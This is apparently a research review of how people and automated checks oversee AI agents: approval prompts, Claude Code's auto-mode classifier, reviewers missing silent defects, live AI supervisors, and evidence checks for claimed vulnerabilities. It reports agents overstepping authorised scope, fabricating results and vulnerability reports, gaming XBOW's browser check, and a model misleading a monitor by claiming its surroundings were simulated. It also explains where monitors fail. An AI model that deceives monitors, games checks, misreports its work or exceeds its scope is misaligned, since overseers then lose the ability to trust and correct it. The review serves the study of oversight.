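Testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, when they had seen few prompts. Approval fatigue does not explain those approvals, though it could explain why testers did worse in long sessions.

One reason may be that prompts give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. The paper gives the example of a prompt to run a project's set-up script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it lets any code inside the script run.

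*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approvals to habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver work, and cautions against taking them as a sign of growing trust.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful at approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70 per cent) than among those who did not (43 per cent). Heavier use of agents does not seem to explain this link, which remained almost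 as strong after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used them. The developers reported their own habits, so the survey does not show how many dangerous commands they approved.

Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes in an agent's code were less likely to approve four types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets. The researchers suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check.

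Many dangerous commands never produce a prompt, because users have approved whole categories of commands in advance. By June 2026, 43 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing it to run any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers this practically equivalent to allowing every command. Another 5 per cent allowed every command outright. If such rules covered half of all dangerous commands and people stopped 13.6 per cent of the rest, people would stop 6.8 per cent of all dangerous commands.

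### Why a rejection rate is not a catch rate

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users are approving by reflex, but the rejection rate alone cannot show this. Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts, 5 of them dangerous, and refuses 30. Those 30 could include all 5 dangerous commands or none of them, so the catch rate could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent. A perfect reviewer, who refused only the 5 dangerous commands, would have a rejection rate of 0.5 per cent.

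OpenAI's figures for Auto-review, a similar check in its Codex agent, show that the refusal rate can be much higher for dangerous actions than for requests overall. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it approved 99.1 per cent of real requests to act outside the agent's restricted working area, so it refused a smaller share than Claude Code's users do. But it refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, such as by weakening security or deleting data irreversibly.

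Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, a far higher share than for commands, which is evidence that they do not approve everything by reflex. A plan usually tells them more about what the agent intends, whereas most permission prompts display a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. Claude Code users decline a plan by choosing "keep planning" and telling the agent what to change, so asking for a different design counts as a rejection. Measuring how often users catch dangerous plans would require planting dangerous steps in them, which Anthropic's experiment did not do.

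### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

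These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each contained serious harm. If the software flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. This could happen if blocked commands themselves caused the software to flag auto mode sessions. The bias could also make auto mode look less safe than it is, and Anthropic has not published the counts needed to tell.

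Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. That would raise the rate of harm under manual approval, however well they reviewed commands. The comparison is consistent with the experiment's result, but it is much weaker evidence that the check prevents harm.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

Anthropic ran the experiment while deciding whether to make the check its default, and published the results to justify doing so. The gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment's design could have widened it. The company has not published the commands or said how many different ones it used. If it used only a few, the results would depend heavily on which ones it chose.

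The testers had little reason to protect the systems they worked on. Unlike a developer who may lose weeks of code by approving a deletion at work, a paid tester loses nothing in a test environment and may want to finish. Some might reasonably have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them more likely to refuse.

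Higher stakes do not guarantee more care, either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems said they approved actions without close review more often than the other developers did, for six of seven types of action.

The published results also don't include a false alarm rate. In an earlier test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, so it does not get its high catch rate by refusing everything. But that test used different actions and an earlier version of the check.

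Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. The closest substitute is a preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants with no professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, for example by reading private messages. In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse every action.

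| | Anthropic's experiment | Yan's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that called for refusal | 1 planted in each session | 7 of 18 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A description in plain language |
| Share of those prompts refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

Yan's participants also refused about 6 per cent of the actions that the task required, which gives a rough false alarm rate. Their catch rate was more than four times the 13.6 per cent of Anthropic's testers, so that figure is not a fixed limit on human attention. The clearer descriptions and the short session may have helped. People also tend to be more alert when problems are common, and more than a third of the prompts in Yan's experiment called for refusal. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

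Refusal rates also depended on the action. Only 12 per cent of that group refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 79 per cent refused a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since people can welcome a helpful action they didn't request.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) responded to Anthropic's article in a blog post with the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepted that constant approval does not lead to safe behaviour, but noted that the check still missed 11 per cent of the commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

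For a penetration test, the experiment's most important limitation is that it planted commands whose danger a reader could in principle see from the text. A login attempt with an invented password looks the same as one with a real password, so a tester who saw only the command would have almost no way to tell that the password was invented. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often people catch fabricated results.

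### How the automatic check decides

Auto mode uses a second language model, separate from the agent, to review proposed actions before they run. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, sets out the order of decisions:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or require a prompt. It sets aside rules so broad that they would let almost any command through.
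2. It allows most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the agent's working folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most commands and network requests, to the second model.

The second model works in two stages. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. On its own, it wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. The second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Adding it reduced wrong blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17 per cent.

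The harness gives the second model only the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and any standing instructions for the project. It withholds the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the second model to approve an action. Mythos 5 misled a different monitor this way, by writing that its surroundings were simulated. The harness also withholds the tools' outputs, which keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the second model.

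The share of dangerous actions that the check misses depends greatly on the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of agents overstepping, from Anthropic's staff | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, before and after Anthropic strengthened the check | 12%, then 7% |
| Planted commands in the August experiment | 11% |

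The 17 per cent comes from so few cases that the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed changes does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

The 81 per cent comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode. It used 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. More than a third of the agents' 253 changes were edits to project files, which the second model never reviewed. Of the actions it did review, it missed 70 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 32 per cent of the harmless ones. Anthropic has made improvements since the test, and ordinary requests are probably less ambiguous. But unclear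 scope is a common problem in hacking runs, and when Anthropic replayed its own 2026 incidents, auto mode blocked between 7 and 66 per cent of the agents' actions.

### When control returns to a person

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to continue. The user can also approve the blocked action from a list. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

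In an unattended run, there may be nobody to answer an approval prompt. In March, Anthropic wrote that the harness would end such a run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the harness refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. The limits therefore no longer guarantee that a hacking agent left alone overnight will stop.

Returning control to a person also helps only if that person then makes a better decision. Yan tested this with a second group of 44 people, for whom a model handled routine actions and passed on the doubtful ones. The model passed on all seven actions that went beyond the task, but participants refused only 54 per cent of them. They saw 10 prompts instead of 18, and should have refused seven of the 10, but did no better than the group that reviewed everything.

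Auto mode also weakens another checkpoint by encouraging the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. A user can still state a limit in the conversation, such as leaving a particular server alone, and the check will block actions that cross it. But the check finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when the harness compacts the history. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen, which in a penetration test would include attacks on systems outside the agreed scope.

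### What the check cannot judge

A command's text may not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command for clearing old build files. The command follows instructions in a separate file, so it deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another.

Researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 63 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the researchers replaced auto mode's decision with Caper, their own system, the figure fell to 7 per cent. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows a model what changed and undoes the command if the model rejects the changes. The researchers used an OpenAI model for both auto mode and Caper, so the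 63 per cent may not apply to auto mode with Anthropic's models.

Caper's method would be hard to apply to a hacking agent, because most of the agent's effects occur on the target. A harness can restore its own copy of a folder, but it cannot undo a request that has reached someone else's server. Caper avoids this problem by cutting off the network, which would also prevent the attack under test. A tester could rehearse commands on a replica of the target if it resembled the real system closely enough.

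Auto mode's check also doesn't receive tool outputs, so it can't distinguish a value the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in the example of an agent that cancels a computing job using a number the user never mentioned, and accepts it to keep hostile text away from the check. The check can block the cancellation because the user didn't name the job, but it would then also block one that used a genuine number.

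If the agent in the practice-server example proposed to log in with "maple-42", the command would have an authorised target and a plausible password. A reviewer would be wrong to block it if the password were real, and allowing it wouldn't show where the agent got the password. If the agent then falsely wrote in its report that the login had worked, auto mode would normally allow the edit without review because the file would be in the agent's own working folder. To catch the false claim, the harness or a person would have to compare it with the server's reply.

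## How often do people find the errors when they review an agent's work?

Someone who reviews finished work has more information than someone who approves a single command at a permission prompt. Even so, in experiments with programmers, technology workers and security analysts, reviewers missed roughly half of the errors that gave no outward sign.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it passed the check but contained a silent defect, an error that produced no warning. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

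Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. Before handing in the work, they could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). Given sampling error alone, the true repair rate could be between about 29 and 51 per cent. They noticed another four defects but failed to fix them, which brings the share noticed to about 45 per cent. The average also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one fixed a scheduling error that merged back-to-back classes into one.

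Programming skill seemed to help people fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Errors of this kind are also common in real incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies reported failures, covers 152 cases in which an agent had limited autonomy and nobody noticed its error in time. In 114 of them, the error was in an output that looked correct. For instance, an agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote a login check with reversed logic, which blocked the people it should have admitted. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw. These cases can't show how often people catch errors, because a collection of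 incidents leaves out the errors that somebody caught.

### Confidence and time as signs of a good review

Participants in the programming experiment were confident whether or not they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three tasks. Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first half and 51 per cent in the second, but their confidence barely changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and at least one participant had begun to suspect a trap.

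Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar pattern among 86 programmers who judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that test whether a function's output is right. The programmers identified 49 per cent of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26 per cent of the correct ones. Tossing a coin would have rejected about half of each, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in either case.

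Explanations did not improve participants' judgement overall. Participants who read inaccurate or incomplete explanations made worse judgements than those who read accurate ones, yet they were more confident than those who had no explanation. This matters for hacking agents, which usually explain their own findings.

Time spent on a task distinguished good reviews from bad ones better than confidence did. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect after finding it. Participants also spent 62 per cent of their time on the successful tasks without typing, compared with 43 per cent on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

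People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat informative, but only when compared with the same person's usual ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. They gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably identify good reviews.

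A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the two groups had different mixes of tasks, so the drop is suggestive at best. If the drop is real, reviewers of a penetration test may miss an invented password that appears after hours of genuine results.

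### Checks that could prove the work wrong

Participants who missed defects had rarely been idle. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review progressed:

| Stage reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Participant made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Check produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
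| Participant fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop-off was between checking the work at all and running a check specific to the task. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for.

The billing task shows why such checks fail. Code that doesn't handle refunds still gives the right total for an example with no refunds or a test with a cancelled charge. It gives the wrong total for a charge followed by an equal refund, which should come to zero. Participants fixed 26 of the 35 defects for which they had produced revealing evidence (74 per cent), but only 2 of the other 36 (6 per cent). Better programmers are more likely both to design a good test and to repair the code, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

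A check is useful only if its result would probably be different if the work were wrong. Suppose 75 per cent of the logins an agent reports are real. If a check passes 95 per cent of real logins and 95 per cent of false ones, a pass leaves the probability at 75 per cent. If it passes 95 per cent of real logins but only 5 per cent of false ones, a pass raises the probability to about 98 per cent:

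0.75 × 0.95 / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05) ≈ 0.98

In the practice-server example, the agent took a page headed "Administration" as proof of access. A reviewer who reloads the page will see the same heading and may feel reassured. A better test is to request the page without logging in. If the same page appears, seeing it doesn't show whether the agent had access.

Delegating the tests to the agent can work if the reviewer understands what they cover. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capital letters, tried it, and found the defect. Others had the agent write tests, ran them, and accepted the result without asking what the tests left out.

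### Three ways of displaying an agent's work

If reviewers miss evidence because the record is long, a better display might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, in which an agent browses the web while the user can watch, take over or read its record.

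In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants and the agent together got this wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

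The second study, with eight of the same participants, compared three types of shorter summary of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to the supporting screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For each type, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
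|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different questions, so some of the gap may be due to differences in how hard the questions were. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes that mistake easy, because the steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out badly.

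For the third study, the researchers recruited 12 new people and added a checklist to the full record, linking each requirement to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9 per cent with the old display and 77.1 per cent with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

That small gain came entirely from participants no longer rejecting right answers, which they had done twice with the old display. The published averages imply that they identified 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with either display.

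With the new display, participants took about 230 seconds instead of 271 when they found an error, and were more confident in their verdict when they missed one, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. With so few people, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger.

The green tick beside each completed requirement may be one reason for the added confidence. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and deliberately followed the agent's record, even where it was wrong, so a step that the agent falsely recorded as done still got a tick. A display for hacking agents would have the same fault if it marked a login as confirmed only because the agent said so. The harness could instead show a tick only for claims that have passed an evidence check.

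### AI supervisors with one chance to intervene

A model can read a long record much faster than a person can. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested five models as live supervisors of agents that handled refunds, product recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. Before each action that could not be undone, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor received the record of the run so far. It could let the action proceed or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run, after which the original agent continued alone.

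An agent may recover without help, so Canale and Soulis subtracted the success it would have had anyway:

gain = success rate after the supervisor's action − success rate after the agent's original action

They continued the run five times from each action. In one case where several models were asked to diagnose a failed run, the agent succeeded in all five continuations with a corrected email and in one of five with its original.

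The live test used 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success. The supervisors did not know which were which.

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Average gain in failing runs | Successful runs in which it intervened | Average gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 0.8 points |
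| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 0 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 0 points |

The supervisors intervened in at least 95 per cent of failing runs but raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points, so intervening did not always mean catching the error. A supervisor could replace a harmless action and leave the mistake in place, or intervene before the mistake had happened.

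GPT-6.1 Sol is an example of the second problem. When it was told that a run had failed and shown the full record, it proposed corrections that raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points when it supervised live. During live supervision, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward.

Needless interventions did no harm on average, though Canale and Soulis do not report how many individual runs the interventions spoiled. The 25 successful runs had been chosen because they still succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time when replayed, so they could probably survive some interference. But when one model diagnosed the failed run with the faulty email, it proposed changing a refund, and the agent's success fell from three of five continuations to none.

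The two best supervisors wrote about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens per decision, while the other three wrote between 1,000 and 1,800. The successful programmers' reviews were also longer, but five models are too few to establish a link between length and success. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the supervisors, had also been the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs, where it worked without extended reasoning. As a supervisor it reasoned at length and did well, which suggests that a reviewer doesn't need to be a stronger model than the agent if it has time to examine each decision.

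No people took part as supervisors, so the results do not show whether models supervise better than people. The share of failing runs was also unusually high, at 71 per cent. If only 5 runs in 100 were failing, a supervisor with DeepSeek's false alarm rate of 12 per cent would interrupt about 11 of the 95 sound runs. Those interruptions matter little when the supervisor acts alone, but they matter more if a person has to respond to each alarm.

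### Security professionals

No study appears to have planted false findings in a hacking agent's output and counted how many of them professionals caught. The closest experiment is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as phishing, meaning attempts to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 professional security analysts to classify 25 emails each.

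One group of 56 analysts saw the agent's verdict and could open its explanation, while a control group of 52 worked without the agent. Bono altered some verdicts so that each queue contained one malicious email labelled "not malicious" and one harmless email labelled "malicious". The analysts had been told that about 5 per cent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts and 20 per cent of its "malicious" verdicts were wrong.

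| Email | Correct, with the agent's verdict | Correct, without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, and the agent cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, and the agent flagged it | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, but the agent cleared it | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless, but the agent flagged it | 46% | 52% |

The agent's correct verdicts on harmless emails prevented many false alarms. But analysts who saw a false all-clear missed 46 per cent of the malicious emails, compared with 17 per cent in the control group. The differences in the second and fourth rows could easily be due to chance.

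The order of the emails may explain part of the effect. Analysts with the agent saw the flagged emails first, so the wrongly cleared one came among 19 harmless ones, where they had less reason to expect it. A third group saw the same order without any verdicts, which could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's published comparison of the altered verdicts leaves that group out. Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it. That would save time, but nobody would catch the emails the agent wrongly clears.

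A hacking agent may also report that it has found no way further into a network. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, observed two testers who received such reports. One accepted the agent's assessment and stopped. The other asked the agent to look further, and it reached machines inside the network.

Their study is the most direct evidence on penetration testers who work with an agent. Forty testers spent eight hours each on copies of the same practice network. Half could use Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and half had no AI. The testers with the agent reported 411 candidate findings. Experts rejected 25.5 per cent of them. Some of the rejected findings lacked evidence, and others repeated the substance of another finding.

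The published averages imply that the experts also rejected about 19 per cent of the 139 findings from testers without AI, and chance could explain the difference. But testers with the agent submitted so many more findings that the experts rejected about 105 of them, compared with about 27 from testers without AI. Testers had already let all 105 through. Nobody counted the bad findings that testers removed before submitting their reports, so the study doesn't show what share they caught.

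Yu, Zhang and colleagues also classified 1,131 occasions on which testers intervened in the agent's work. The tester specified the next step in 48 per cent of them and pointed out an error in only 40 (3.5 per cent). That low number could mean the testers missed errors or that there were few to correct.

Supervision did not keep the agents within the authorised scope either. Fifteen of the 20 testers with an agent took at least one action outside it, compared with two of the 20 without an agent. In one case, the agent listed a forbidden network among several options, the tester chose it, and the agent treated the choice as permission. In the university test by Lin and colleagues, trained monitors watched every session live and saw no out-of-scope activity, so the test does not show how often they would have caught it.

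### How far the results carry over

Security professionals should do better than the average participant in the programming experiment, because skill seemed to help there and they can test many claims against the target. But Bono's professional analysts accepted nearly half of the false all-clears even with the evidence in front of them. Skill with AI is a less certain advantage. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that players with little capture-the-flag experience but strong AI skills achieved competitive scores, but they had flags to confirm success, which penetration testers lack.

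The amount of evidence is a bigger problem. The programmers reviewed one function at a time, and the technology workers had about five minutes per answer in the last display study. The 20 testers with agents produced 2,250 files of logs and results, about 112 each, and the evidence for one finding was often spread across several files. A reviewer would have to find the output that confirms or refutes a finding before interpreting it, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in long runs than in short tasks.

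*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) provides a rare count of the errors a person caught during long scientific work. Across three experiments, the human scientist detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the subordinate agents' errors. These figures understate what the scientist could have found, because other agents caught many of the errors. The scientist often found problems by looking at graphs of the results, while the agents relied more on code and logs. The equivalent in a penetration test would be to look at what the target returned before reading the agent's account of it.

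Harnesses can make that easier. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an agent to investigate alerts and draft reports for a university's security centre. Analysts used it on only three alerts in its first four weeks. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots, which the model could not invent, of the pages the agent consulted. Analysts used the agent on 105 more alerts over the next two months.

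The study cannot show how many errors the analysts missed, but it does describe one they caught. An alert mentioned a known piece of malware as background, and the agent reported it as if it were on the computer under investigation. The agent had looked the malware up in a public database, but even a genuine screenshot of that entry would not have shown that the malware was on the computer.

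## How are claimed vulnerabilities checked before anyone acts on them?

To pass an evidence check, an agent that claims a security flaw must produce an effect that separate software can observe on an authorised target. Some flaws can't be tested this way, so people have to judge those claims. During 2026, many software projects received claims faster than people could judge them.

### Effects that software can observe

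An agent that runs commands on a target can still report false findings. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt describes an agent that seemed to have read the target's password file. Because of a quoting mistake in its command, it had read its own machine's password file instead. The output was genuine, so a reviewer who searched the trajectory for it would have found it even though the finding was false.

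Dolan-Gavitt builds hacking agents at the security company XBOW. When XBOW just asked a model whether a flaw was real, the model approved far too many false ones. The company now has the model submit evidence, which ordinary code checks. The simplest evidence is a canary, a random string that a tester hides where no outsider should be able to read it, such as in a database or on an administrator's page. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly reached the hiding place, because it could not have guessed the string. The flag in a capture-the-flag exercise works the same way.

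Some checks, unlike canaries, don't need the cooperation of whoever runs the target. If an agent claims that it can slip its own commands into a website's database, the checker asks for two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and another for five. It then sends both itself and times the replies. For a flaw that lets an outsider run code in a visitor's browser, the checker opens the address the agent supplies in a browser and looks for an agreed message on the right site. The agent can adapt its evidence to each target, which Dolan-Gavitt considers the main advantage over older scanners.

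OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes a tool that tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment. Triggering a flaw is better evidence than an argument from reading the code, but the check is independent of the agent only if something other than the model decides whether the attempt worked.

### Rare flaws and strict checks

Most suspected flaws turn out not to be real, so even a fairly accurate check lets through many false claims. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are real:

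| Check | Real claims passed | False claims passed | Share of passed claims that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 95% of real and 5% of false claims | 95 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 68% |
| Passes 95% of real and 0.5% of false claims | 95 of 100 | About 5 of 900 | 95% |
| Passes 70% of real and 0.5% of false claims | 70 of 100 | About 5 of 900 | 94% |

The second and third checks look almost equally good to someone who sees only the claims that pass, but the second discards 5 real flaws and the third discards 30. A vendor can therefore advertise a very low rate of false findings without revealing how many real flaws its check rejects.

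Raising the share of claims that are real can help as much as improving the check. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were real, the first check would pass 475 real claims and 25 false ones, so 95 per cent of the claims it passed would be real.

A developer often has to choose between more false findings and more missed flaws. A lenient test of whether an agent can read any file on a server accepts one request that returns a well-known system file. A strict test requires a working program that fetches whichever file the checker names. Dolan-Gavitt expects the lenient test to produce more false findings and the strict one to miss more flaws. For instance, a flaw that exposes only some files might fail the strict test. A company examining its own product before release may prefer the lenient test, while a volunteer who receives reports from strangers has good reason to want the strict one.

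### The limits of "zero false positives"

The talk's title promises zero false positives, but the talk describes several exceptions. For example, checks that rely on signs of a flaw instead of a planted string have "somewhat higher" rates of false positives.

Agents also satisfied XBOW's browser check three times without finding a flaw. In one case, the agent submitted an address that made the browser display the agreed message without any help from the target. In another, the agent could falsify the browser's history because the developers had switched off a browser protection. In the third, a rule accepted a line in the browser's log as proof. XBOW's canaries have been more reliable because they are random strings, which are hard to predict.

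Even a retrieved canary doesn't prove a vulnerability if the agent reached it by an ordinary route. XBOW's testers had to change the default passwords on their targets because agents otherwise "solved" many of the targets by logging in as the administrator. Some software also exposes files on purpose. Many programs for home storage devices let their users read any file on the machine, so an agent that retrieves a canary there has only used an intended feature.

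Flaws in a program's rules are the hardest to test automatically. Respondents to a survey reported in ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* gave the example of a discount coupon that should work only once per customer. Software can detect that a coupon worked twice, but it cannot identify this as a flaw unless someone has written down the shop's rule. Flaws that show one customer another customer's records present the same problem, because some users are supposed to see other people's records.

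A tester who understands the rules can test some of these cases cleanly by planting canaries by hand, for example in another user's private profile. XBOW used this method to find a permissions flaw in Redmine, a project management program. Dolan-Gavitt's rule of thumb is that the method suits flaws that leak information. It would not reveal a flaw that lets an attacker delete an order without reading anything.

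### Invented and overstated reports at curl

Few recipients of vulnerability reports have documented them as fully as the curl project. curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations and a small team of developers who maintain it. In May 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* that the team was getting more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

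Since 2019, curl had paid over $100,000 in bug bounties, or cash rewards, for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15 per cent of reports used to be confirmed, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) classed about 20 per cent of submissions by July of that year as "AI slop". He suspected that AI had also misled the people who sent many of the other invalid reports.

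Some of the slop reports were entirely fabricated. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives an example that names a function curl does not have and includes an invented debugging session for a crash that does not happen. Stenberg ended curl's bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for such reports. curl may have been an unusually bad case, since HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, found that report volumes at comparable projects such as Ruby and Node had stayed flat or fallen slightly.

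Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of curl's reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16 per cent by April, but volume had doubled. In 2025, fewer than 5 of every 100 reports were vulnerabilities and more than 95 were not. With 200 reports in place of those 100, a 15 per cent rate gives 30 vulnerabilities and 170 other reports, so the team would have more invalid claims to reject even though the confirmed share had tripled. About half of those 170 would still be useful, since around 43 per cent of curl's reports in 2026 described an ordinary bug. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer.

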